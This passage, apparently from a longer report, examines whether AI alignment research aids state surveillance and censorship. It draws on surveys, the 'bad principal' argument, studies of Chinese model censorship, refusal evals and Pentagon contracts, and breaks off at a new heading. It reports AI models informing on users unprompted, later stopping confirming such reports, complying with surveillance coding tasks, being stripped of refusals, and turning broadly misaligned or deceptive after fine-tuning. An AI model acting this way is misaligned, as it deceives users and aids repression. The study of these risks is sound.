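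The researchers also looked more closely at a random subset of 100 papers and patents, in which 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about humans. The data could be about bodies and faces, everyday activities such as shopping, or places such as homes, streets and offices. The United States and China produced by far the most papers that led to surveillance patents. Among institutions, Microsoft produced the most, followed by Carnegie Mellon University and MIT, according to Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works.

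Kalluri and colleagues also found that the papers' wording often hid what the technology was for. Many used "object" to include people, so a paper on tracking objects might be about tracking pedestrians. Birhane said the team had found "pervasive and normalised surveillance", contrary to the usual story that only a small part of computer vision research is harmful.

The 90 per cent figure refers to extracting data about humans, which is not the same as spying on them. A driverless car, for example, has to detect pedestrians to brake for them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, used a narrower definition. It counted English-language papers from 2015 to 2019 on tasks such as facial recognition, which someone could use to watch individuals or groups. These made up about 5 to 8 per cent of computer vision research, depending on the region and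 year.

Both results can be right, because few vision papers are about recognising faces or counting crowds, but a general method for finding shapes in an image can still end up in a surveillance patent. CSET found that the most common tasks were general-purpose ones that could improve many applications. The CSET count is the better evidence of what researchers set out to do, and the Kalluri study of where research can lead. Neither shows how many police forces used the research, since many patents never become products.

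The study documents a path from academic computer vision research to surveillance technology. It doesn't measure alignment research, because its papers come from a single vision conference and stop in 2020, before chatbots made alignment training commercially important. A similar study of alignment would have to trace who used alignment papers. Patents would be a poor guide, because an agency can rent a chatbot without patenting anything.

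The study's funding counts somewhat against the claim that the safety community wants more surveillance. Kalluri had support from an AI fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a large share of AI safety research. One fellowship is weak evidence about a whole field, but some of the field's money did go to a critic of surveillance research.

### What AI researchers in general worry about

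The two biggest surveys cover AI researchers of every kind, most of whom don't work on safety. The older one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), drew responses in autumn 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of these, 1,345 rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three per cent said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, the same share as for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. False information (86 per cent) and the manipulation of public opinion (79 per cent) ranked higher.

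Most of these researchers considered AI-enabled repression a serious danger, or said so when someone suggested it. The answers don't show whether they thought it especially likely or especially terrible. Only 15 per cent of the people contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI's risks.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that the survey emphasised speculation about human extinction with no account of how it would happen, and that such notions served as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers took existential risk seriously, though not to the exclusion of everything else. Van Erven's objection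 matters less for the question about authoritarian rulers, which at least specifies who would use AI and for what.

The newer survey let people answer in their own words. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited almost 100,000 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the 3,718 answers and sorted them into about fifty categories, sometimes putting one answer in two or three. These are some of the results:

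| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

There was no category for surveillance or policing, but answers about them could have gone under privacy, power concentration or malicious use. Even if every answer in those three categories was about surveillance, which is very unlikely, the total would be less than a fifth. One researcher, whose answer went under "uncritical use", worried about people blindly relying on AI for tasks that included "predicting crime".

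The contrast with the 73 per cent in the earlier survey comes largely from the wording. Many people will tick "substantial concern" next to a frightening scenario that they would never have named as their greatest worry. People can cite the first survey to show that researchers care about surveillance, or the second to show that they don't. Only the second is evidence about whether researchers are "mainly" concerned with it, because it made respondents choose.

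Worries about privacy and existential risk may also go together. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who believed human-level AI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name privacy (5 per cent against 2 per cent) and existential risk or alignment (5 per cent against 1 per cent). The numbers are small and correlation proves little, but they don't suggest that people who worry about rogue AI are indifferent to privacy.

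### What safety researchers worry about

Surveys of safety researchers are smaller, and most start by asking about catastrophe. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, from 2021, went to 135 researchers, of whom 75 replied. Respondents were told to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide their probability among five scenarios for how it happened and an "other" option. On average they found all the scenarios roughly equally likely, though individuals disagreed strongly. Deliberate misuse was one of the five. A permanent surveillance state would presumably have counted as misuse or as "other", but the survey can't show how many respondents had it in mind.

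The 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* show more about how people reason. Seven interviewees accepted the story of a takeover by a misaligned system to some degree, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Misuse also came up several times, and some interviewees were more worried about extreme inequality or the collapse of human institutions. They were most excited about research on interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), tests of models' behaviour, and governance. The interviewer had chosen people who already took existential risk seriously, and nobody from MIRI took part.

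In *Expert Survey*, a 2025 study, 53 experts rated 105 areas of technical safety and security research. They favoured work on better oversight of AI agents and on early warning and monitoring, including tests of whether models can deceive people or help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Most of the monitoring they wanted was of AI systems. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally did not believe that current research was on track to solve alignment, their original problem.

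*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives a similar impression in its list of safety teams at Google DeepMind, which work on subjects such as interpretability, oversight of AI systems and loss of control. The team responsible for preventing misuse trains models to refuse dangerous requests, except that it also bans users' accounts, which involves judging people and is the closest thing on the list to policing.

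Concern about authoritarian uses of AI seems to be growing. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees whether people working on existential risks should put more or less effort into various problems. Of the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, 43 wanted more effort on "AI-enabled human takeover", for example the creation of a permanent authoritarian state. They leaned slightly towards putting less effort into takeover by misaligned AI. One respondent wanted to leave AI-enabled bioterrorism largely to national security agencies, partly because those agencies were a more likely source of authoritarian risks.

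This is the best evidence that surveillance and repression might be becoming a main concern of the field, but it is easy to overinterpret. The question was about where extra effort would help, and people can want more work on a neglected problem without thinking it the biggest one. Critics also pointed out that the organisers had invited many people with similar views and given them memos promoting this priority. The organisers thought the effect was smaller than the critics suggested. In any case, the attendees who wanted more work on the problem wanted to prevent an authoritarian state.

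### "At least 10% as important"

The safety community's introductory website, AISafety.info, answers the question "Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?" It accepts that AI might one day make dissent virtually impossible and help to create a stable, worldwide totalitarian state. It mentions researchers including Daniel Kokotajlo, who has speculated that language models could give authoritarian regimes powerful tools of persuasion, and Richard Ngo, who argues that rulers who can hand the work of control to AI will find it easier to consolidate power. But it argues that preventing misuse is not enough, because even well-intentioned people could cause a catastrophe with a misaligned system. On the same site, *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* notes that Western companies controlled access to the best models in early 2024 and had an incentive not to help totalitarian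 governments, for fear of a public backlash. It warns that this might change as powerful models become available to smaller actors.

One version of the answer quotes an estimate that Buck Shlegeris gave in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. A Chinese dissident who lived abroad and worked in machine learning asked whether others feared that totalitarian regimes would use AI alignment methods. The writer had got a first taste of that future from China's zero-COVID policy, which included location tracking and an app that determined where people could go. Shlegeris replied that the prospect was "very scary" and that he thought this kind of risk was "at least 10% as important" as the AI takeover risks he worked on.

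He gave the figure as a minimum, in a forum comment and without any calculation. It is still useful because it puts a number on a view that other researchers express only vaguely.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good and has sent many of them into AI safety, ranks the problem similarly in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. It considers totalitarianism potentially very important but "somewhat less of a priority" than its highest-ranked problems, because a regime would have to get through several unlikely steps to become permanent. Some of its suggestions, such as protecting democratic institutions and stopping dictators from misusing AI, are the opposite of helping police watch people.

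### If motives don't settle what a field does

A critic could accept all of this and still object, with some justification, that what researchers say they fear doesn't matter. People who wanted to help a government watch its citizens would have good reason to hide it in a survey. Published research is harder to fake than a survey answer, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* compared ethics and safety papers and found facial recognition almost only in the ethics papers. Still, the history of computer vision suggests that a field can supply surveillance technology even if most people in it are thinking about something else.

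In the UCL survey, nearly a quarter of the answers about researchers' greatest worry mentioned misuse, malicious use, overuse or uncritical use, all of which place the problem with whoever uses the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues saw some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for what happens next. A researcher who thinks this way may never ask who is citing their papers. But most respondents didn't hold this view consistently, since two thirds also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects on the world.

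People who fear surveillance don't necessarily work against it, either, as Barez and colleagues' complaint about neglected safeguards suggests. And Bostrom warned about despots but still gave governments an argument for watching everyone.

None of this supports the claim about motive, because a critic who says that motives are irrelevant can't also say that safety researchers are mainly concerned with policing. Chen's argument doesn't depend on that claim. The reformers in Murakawa's history sincerely wanted to protect Black Americans, so even a survey showing that safety researchers have good intentions couldn't refute Chen's argument.

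## 2022 to 2026: Alignment methods in the hands of a state

A critic of AI safety can make a simpler case than Chen's, without relying on claims about researchers' motives. The dual-use argument is that a government that wants to control its citizens should get more from an aligned system than from an unreliable one. Many people in the AI safety community accept this argument but disagree about how much harm will follow and whether researchers should do anything differently because of it.

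### The bad principal problem

The Chinese dissident whose question prompted Buck Shlegeris's "10%" estimate argued that totalitarian governments will want to use AI to extend their power, and that alignment research, which aims to let people embed their values in AI, will let those governments embed theirs. The dissident suspected that zero-COVID had collapsed largely because it cost too much, and feared that by 2030 AI would make a similar policy affordable. One person who replied was less worried, because alignment looked so hard that humanity would be lucky if an advanced AI followed anybody's values.

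*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), which advises governments and foundations that might fund alignment research, calls this the "bad principal problem". One of its examples is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. Alignment would make the system more useful to such a government and safer for it to use. A ruler might withhold police files from software that could cause a catastrophic accident but hand them to software that reliably obeys.

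The problem arises only when the principal wants to do harm. Guest and colleagues treat the developer as the principal, so better alignment makes a public chatbot more likely to refuse a user's harmful request. OpenAI first trained an early version of GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in AI and gave names and reasons. OpenAI then trained it to be less harmful.

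The same research could therefore protect or endanger the people on the police analyst's protest list. Better alignment protects them if the analyst uses a commercial chatbot whose developer forbids political profiling, but it makes the list more accurate if the police train their own model or the developer has agreed to the work.

Guest and colleagues recommend keeping powerful systems away from malicious principals. Governments could license the development of such systems and restrict access to large computing clusters. Developers could guard their models' weights, because anyone who obtains the weights can retrain the model to serve someone else. In 2023, removing most of a language model's safeguards this way cost only a few hundred dollars. But these remedies mostly rely on governments to decide who is malicious. Citizens can't count on their state to deny a licence to its own police,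 even though it can deny chips to another state.

The paper lists four ways alignment work could backfire, roughly in order of expected harm, with the risk of a bad principal last. Guest and colleagues did not justify the order. They remained confident that alignment research was worth funding.

### Obedience and the limits on dictators

Some alignment researchers go further and hold that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it. An obedient model will write code for a dangerous project. Tools that show how a model works also help its developers build the next one faster. On this view, researchers can continue their work, but they have to think about who will apply the results and can't assume that a project will help humanity just because it is about safety.

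One objection is that when a model faithfully serves a tyrant, the failure is political, because the alignment methods worked. People who think an uncontrolled AI is much more likely to destroy the world than an obedient one can reasonably keep working on obedience, even if some governments will abuse it. That is a good reason to do the research, but anyone who gives it accepts the critics' point that the research makes such abuse possible.

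A more pessimistic argument is that AI could weaken the limits that used to hold dictators back. Stalin could never be sure that his subordinates were loyal, and the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, depended on informants who made mistakes and sometimes changed sides. A ruler whose AI systems watch the population and carry out orders needs far fewer people who might refuse. Some who make this argument conclude that slowing AI down would be wiser than making it controllable, and that alignment researchers should consider keeping their results private.

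The usual reply is that companies will build powerful AI whether or not they can control it, so giving up on alignment would lead to uncontrolled AI rather than no AI. Keeping the methods secret also seems a poor remedy, because the large companies and governments that the argument warns about would still have them. Some safety research would hardly help a dictator. For example, a convincing demonstration that a model deceives its operators would, if anything, make a dictator more reluctant to rely on it.

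### How developers control what a model says

Ball and Hackemann provide the most detailed evidence that governments and companies already use alignment methods in this way. ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, chose their paper for an oral presentation in July 2026. In their summary of the paper, they say they are worried about a person who deliberately misuses alignment methods, rather than an AI that pursues the wrong goals.

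Every form of alignment suppresses or changes some of what a model would otherwise produce, so a definition of misuse has to separate it from ordinary moderation. The paper counts a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of billions of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. Only states and the companies that train the underlying models can misuse alignment on a large scale.

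A developer can intervene when choosing the training data, when training the model to prefer some answers to others, or while the model is running. Ball and Hackemann compare what each requires:

| | Filtering the training data | Preference training | Runtime controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The original training process | The model's weights | The running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
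| Technical skill | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

**Filtering the training data.** A language model first learns from a large collection of text. Developers routinely remove duplicates, personal information and pornography from it, using lists of banned words and websites or a second model that scores each page. A censor can use the same tools to remove mentions of a historical event or, with more skill, a whole point of view. Only a rich organisation can afford to retrain a large model from scratch, but the resulting model can't repeat a removed fact unless someone supplies it later.

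Chinese companies start by filtering out "problematic" information and compiling keywords that violate "core socialist values", according to a Financial Times article that Ball and Hackemann cite. The Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Censorship can also spread unintentionally. Western models give somewhat censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available in that script.

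The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the main model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Newer methods replace many of the human judgements with written principles. A censor could hire only people who share the government's views to compare the answers, or just rewrite the principles. The model may still contain information about the forbidden subject, which users can sometimes extract with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions.

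China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models give "safe" answers, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

**Runtime controls.** Most chatbots receive a system prompt, hidden instructions that the developer adds to each conversation. Many also have classifiers, separate programs that check questions or answers and block forbidden ones. Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had flagged it.

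The main Western example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, and the chatbot's tone soon changed, apparently because of edits to its system prompt. It later promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann describe this as deliberate, while xAI blamed an unauthorised change. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led Grok to praise Hitler. The praise of Hitler was a failure of alignment in the narrow sense, since Musk presumably didn't want it. Better alignment would have let him slant Grok's answers without causing a scandal.

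These methods draw on alignment research to different degrees. Censors used keyword lists long before anyone worked on alignment. Writing a system prompt takes no technical skill, although the prompt works well only because earlier training taught the model to follow instructions. Preference training has the strongest connection, because safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped to develop it in 2017. China's lists of prompts to refuse are therefore good evidence that a state uses methods from AI safety for political control, but they don't show that this is the main use of those methods.

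### Should alignment research stop?

Ball and Hackemann consider two objections from opposite directions. One is that alignment research should stop if the danger is so serious. A libertarian might add that adults can decide what to read. People can write extremist pamphlets in Microsoft Word, and nobody expects Microsoft to inspect every document. On this view even jailbreaks have some value, because they let people get round a censor's restrictions, as virtual private networks do with national firewalls.

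They reject this conclusion because unaligned models also hurt people. They cite reports of suicides linked to chatbots that lacked adequate safeguards, and they expect criminals and terrorists to exploit models that refuse nothing. The danger would also grow as AI systems act with less supervision. These reasons support having safeguards but don't show that every improvement in control does more good than harm, and the paper doesn't compare the two.

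The opposite objection is that the danger is exaggerated. Governments can censor AI without alignment methods, for instance by banning foreign models, and liberal democracies have safeguards such as constitutions, courts and the EU's AI Act. Ball and Hackemann reply that laws protect people only where the state is willing and able to enforce them. In the United States, the constitution would probably stop the government from ordering companies to censor their models, but might protect an owner who chose to slant one.

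The point about bans is weaker than it looks, because a ban keeps out foreign models but doesn't restrict what domestic ones produce. A government that wants its citizens to have capable chatbots that never discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre needs some way to control the chatbots' output.

To reduce the danger, Ball and Hackemann want companies to tell independent auditors, at a minimum, how they aligned their models. They also call for standard tests of what models suppress, more competition between developers, and researchers who are more open about how others could misuse their work. ICML requires an impact statement for each paper but lets many researchers use a single stock sentence.

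### Why censorship is not policing

None of these cases involves the police. A censored chatbot withholds information from everyone who asks, without identifying them or acting against them, and policing depends on both. The paper is strong evidence about control of information, but it can't establish that alignment research serves surveillance.

Later studies of censorship have the same limitation. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu) found that Chinese models refused political questions substantially more often than foreign models did. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the pattern behind the refusals by giving ten models the same requests in different settings. The Chinese models refused more often when a request was about China than when it was about a foreign or fictional country. They also refused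 requests to help organise collective action more often than requests to express an opinion, even if the action was peaceful and supported the government.

This resembles earlier findings that Chinese internet censors often tolerated criticism but suppressed calls to assemble. Liu and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused the pattern, since Chinese and American models also differ in their data and design. They point out that censorship is only one part of an authoritarian system, which also monitors the population. A model's restrictions can reproduce the list of forbidden subjects without the monitoring.

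Models from democratic countries may also spread censorship. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about content, gave ten commercial models seven political requests, for things like critical pamphlets and limericks. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports that the models were much more willing to criticise governments that allow criticism, such as those of Chile and Japan. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that a model's refusals to criticise governments could suppress speech in every product that uses the model.

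*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports a result somewhat closer to policing. Safety-trained models routinely refused to help people get round rules, including deeply unjust rules and rules imposed by an illegitimate authority, without any censor having to ask for this. Someone trying to evade an unjust curfew would therefore get less help, although the model still wouldn't tell the police.

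### A surveillance pipeline, step by step

To see where alignment research might matter to the police, suppose the police in a city of 500,000 people want a list of likely protest organisers. They have arrest reports, number-plate camera readings, public social media posts, and location data bought from a broker. They need to merge the records, work out which ones belong to the same person, summarise each person's file and rank the results.

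Merging the records is ordinary database work that programmers have done for decades. A coding assistant can speed it up, but the work requires no alignment research.

Linking identities relies mostly on statistics, and statisticians developed the standard methods in the 1960s. Suppose two records share a surname that one person in 1,000 has and a date of birth that one person in 25,000 has. If surnames and birthdays are unrelated, a randomly chosen person has a 1 in 25 million chance of matching both. In a city of 500,000, the expected number of accidental matches is only 0.02, so the two records almost certainly belong to the same person. Face recognition can link photographs to names, but it comes from the computer vision research that Kalluri and colleagues studied. A language model mainly helps with untidy cases, such as nicknames and misspelt addresses.

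Summarising the files gains the most from alignment research. A model trained only on raw text tends to continue a document rather than follow instructions about it. After instruction training, it can read an officer's notes and a year of posts and write a paragraph about the person's role in demonstrations. Before such models existed, a human analyst had to write these summaries. At ten minutes per file, 500,000 files would take about 83,000 hours, or more than forty years of full-time work.

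If 1 per cent of the model's summaries contain a fabrication, 5,000 residents will have a false statement in their files. Research that makes models indicate uncertainty more accurately would help those residents and also make the files more useful to the police.

Ranking people by risk needs little or no alignment research. Police in Los Angeles were labelling people "chronic offenders" long before chatbots existed. The US National Security Agency's SKYNET programme used phone records from 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate how likely each person was to have links to terrorism. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes predictive policing as built on surveillance data and statistical prediction. Alignment ideas might still improve these rankings, since a central aim of alignment is to stop a system from learning something other than what its principal wants, such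 as the habits of the officers who made the arrests.

How refusal training affects the summaries and rankings depends on who controls it. It may stop the police from using a commercial model to profile people by their politics, but if the police control the model, it could stop an auditor from finding out how the system calculates its scores.

Alignment research thus contributes most where the police need software to read and write, and very little to the collection and matching of data.

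### Do models refuse surveillance work?

Whether refusal training protects anyone depends on how the request is presented. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios in which a government or company tries to gain undue power. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests. GPT-5.4, for instance, refused to design a system to identify protest organisers by their faces. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of the direct requests, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent.

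By contrast, all five models almost always complied when asked to make a routine change to existing software, even though the surrounding code made the software's authoritarian purpose obvious. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what it was for. Opus 4.6 once refused to improve a program for finding and disrupting political dissidents, but such refusals were very rare.

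OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts, which it attributed to China, for using ChatGPT to debug a tool that monitored social media for human rights protests.

Hall used other language models to score the answers and had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human judgements. He is unsure how often models should refuse. An official's request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could be harmless administration or part of a system of repression, and a model usually can't tell which. A company that trained its models to refuse every such request would overrule elected governments, often by mistake.

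Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, met much less resistance from ChatGPT's free website, which gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. Several of the requests matched steps in the pipeline. ChatGPT wrote code to connect phone numbers with names and a program to rank the most influential members of a chat group. When asked to classify large numbers of people by their politics, it described suitable methods but declined to write the program.

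The contrast with GPT-5.4's perfect score on direct requests probably has more than one cause. Hussain and Vincent included requests that an ordinary engineer might make, such as one about a network of cameras, while Hall's direct requests were openly authoritarian. The website also didn't disclose which model it was using. The figure of 33 out of 55 comes from hand-picked prompts, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT assists with surveillance in general.

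In *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI assistant would inform on the person using it. They created 330 fictional scenarios set in companies, schools and police forces. In each, the assistant had to summarise a folder of documents and could also send emails. All but 27 of the folders contained something it might report. Some folders described serious wrongdoing, such as deaths in custody, and others described an employee's religion or job search.

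Six of the ten models sometimes reported without being instructed to. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in over 90 per cent of scenarios and the Chinese model GLM 5.1 in over 35 per cent, while the other four rarely did. The researchers then had another model rewrite the agent's system prompt to encourage reporting, which cost less than $12. With the new prompt, nine of the ten models reported in 75 to 97 per cent of scenarios, and most sent no reports about the innocent folders.

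In about 36 per cent of its original runs on employees' private lives, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the employer to a government body for spying on staff. With the new prompt, it sent most of its reports on private matters to people inside the organisation, as the operator wanted. Four models had also always confirmed that they had made a report when the user asked, but after one more line of instructions they did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

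This is the clearest experimental support for the bad principal argument, because models that are good at following instructions also followed these ones well. However, it is a simulation with invented documents, and Jeong and colleagues knew of no confirmed case outside the laboratory.

A state could also choose a model that rarely refuses, or modify one that often does. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defence developer EdgeRunner AI raised the share of sensitive military questions its own model answered from 3 per cent to about 70 per cent, with an average loss of only 2 per cent on other military tasks. Refusal training therefore protects much better against users than against an organisation that has the model's weights.

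### What training for surveillance does to a model

Training a model to do surveillance might have side effects that even a bad principal would dislike. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model has learned to play many characters, and that training on harmful answers makes it more likely to play a malicious one.

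*Emergent misalignment and the Anthropic dispute*, a forum post from early 2026, describes a small test of whether surveillance could have this effect. The experimenters trained copies of a small language model on 3,000 questions and answers that showed disregard for privacy, then asked them unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers. The original model gave misaligned answers 0.25 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 11.25 per cent after training on a strong version of the privacy data, but stayed at 0.25 per cent after training on a weak version.

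The post concludes that training advanced models for mass surveillance would be risky, but its experiment supports this only weakly. The training answers were incorrect or encouraged bad practices, such as leaving two-factor authentication off, so the model may have learned to give bad advice rather than to watch people. A police force would more likely train its model on accurate summaries of real files. The weak version had no effect, which also suggests that milder training might be harmless.

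Later work gives more reasons to be cautious about the 11.25 per cent figure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight models and thirteen sets of training data, found that the rate depends on the data, the model and the training method. Two models with the same rate may also be misaligned in completely different ways.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests that a careful developer could avoid making a model broadly misaligned by accident. Its example is a defence ministry that trains a model to refuse less and accidentally gets one that deceives its users. In the experiments, models mastered the task they were being trained for before they became broadly misaligned, so a ministry that stopped training early enough might get the behaviour it wanted without the deception.

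Alignment researchers are also looking for ways to prevent emergent misalignment. One method, still unreliable, is to ask for the bad behaviour explicitly during training, so that the model associates it with the request and behaves normally otherwise. Any company that adapts a model for its own business could cause the problem by accident, so a reliable method would be useful. It would also remove one of the few technical reasons for a security agency not to train a model for mass surveillance.

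## 2024 to 2025: Security contracts, and the case for and against taking part

A security agency can buy access to a capable language model from a company instead of training its own. This was still difficult at the start of 2024, when OpenAI's rules banned military use and Google had promised to stay out of weapons and some kinds of surveillance. By the end of 2025, both companies had dropped those limits and held Pentagon contracts. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded with safety as its stated purpose, also had a Pentagon contract by then.

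These deals are directly relevant to the claim about how safety research is used, because they gave soldiers and intelligence analysts models that developers had trained with alignment methods. They are much weaker evidence of what safety researchers want, since researchers do not usually negotiate their employers' contracts.

### New terms for governments

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned customers from using its models for "military and warfare". The company rewrote the policy that week without announcing the change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the new version dropped the general ban on military use but still forbade users to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said it wanted a clearer policy. A spokesperson later said the company hoped to pursue some national security work,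 such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems who had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new policy put legality ahead of safety. Much of what armies do is legal, so a policy that only requires customers to obey the law prohibits very little of it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought OpenAI could now support almost any military operation as long as it avoided weapons, narrowly defined. The old ban may also have had little effect, since OpenAI had declined the year before to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it.

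Anthropic kept its general rules but made exceptions for selected agencies. In June 2024 it announced that they could use its Claude models for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Its examples were combating human trafficking, exposing covert influence campaigns and warning of military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The bans on domestic surveillance, weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious hacking remained. The exceptions applied only to models that Anthropic did not think substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

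Foreign and domestic intelligence are easier to separate in a contract than in practice, because foreigners exchange messages with people in the United States. An analyst who summarises a foreigner's messages will also read messages from those people.

In October 2024, on the day the White House published a national security memorandum on AI, OpenAI (2024) set out its case for security work. The company's policy and national security teams would check each proposed use against its rules and a list of values. The statement did not mention the police, and its examples were mild: helping to defend networks, doing research with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and reducing paperwork for an aid agency.

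Two weeks later, Anthropic and Palantir announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on a system that can hold information classified up to "secret". Palantir builds software that combines and searches large collections of data, and its customers include ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The companies said Claude would process large amounts of complex data, find patterns and help officials review documents. These tasks match the summarising stage of the protest-organiser pipeline, where alignment research contributes most. Palantir's chief technology officer said an insurer had used 78 Claude-based agents to cut the time for part of its underwriting from two weeks to three hours, and promised the government the same advantage.

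The deal divided the AI safety community. Some critics concluded that Anthropic's idea of safety covered only harm that nobody intended, which is close to the narrow definition of misalignment. That is too strong, since the company still prohibited many harms that a customer might intend. But the critics were right that whether a deliberate harm counted as a safety problem now depended partly on who the customer was.

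### Google drops its pledge

Google's change explicitly concerned surveillance. After the protests over Project Maven, the company had promised not to build technologies that gather or use information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". In February, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had removed this wording from its AI principles, along with the pledge on weapons. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

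Google's old pledge was weaker than it sounded. Governments do not agree on norms for surveillance, so Google could have defended much police work under it. Still, employees could quote it when they objected to a contract.

Google replaced the pledge with a geopolitical argument. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies should support national security. OpenAI had used nearly the same sentence the previous October, including the phrase "respect for human rights". Hassabis also runs the laboratory behind Shah and colleagues' plan for technical safety research, so, as with Anthropic, the same organisation was doing safety research and seeking security work.

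### From safety to security in Britain

Ten days after Google's announcement, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had come out of the 2023 summit that helped prompt Chen's essay. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would gain a criminal misuse team that worked with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. UKTN (2025) reported that the fact-checking organisation Full Fact objected to the narrower remit.

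This is closer to what Chen feared than the Los Angeles programmes were, because a government redefined the subject and left discrimination out. However, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee in a letter that other parts of the department were working on bias, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Kyle also said publicly that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. If they were right, the new name mostly described what the institute already did, although the criminal misuse team was new.

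The team studies crimes that people commit with AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* mentions cybercrime and impersonation scams. A related project deals with images of child sexual abuse. The institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes precautions for developers, written with the child protection group Thorn, and a law the institute helped to shape, which lets authorised organisations test whether a model can produce such images. Both measures deal with what AI models can produce, not with watching the public.

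Criminal misuse is also only one item in the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, which includes systems that escape human control and AI that manipulates people. Kyle ended his letter by warning that some risks might come "from the models themselves". The institute's work is therefore good evidence that part of the safety community works on crime alongside the ministry that runs policing, but not that the institute builds surveillance tools.

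The same announcement included a less noticed agreement with Anthropic, signed that day, to explore how Claude could improve public services. This raises a different problem, because the government was now testing the company's models for danger while considering whether to buy more of them.

### What the Pentagon bought

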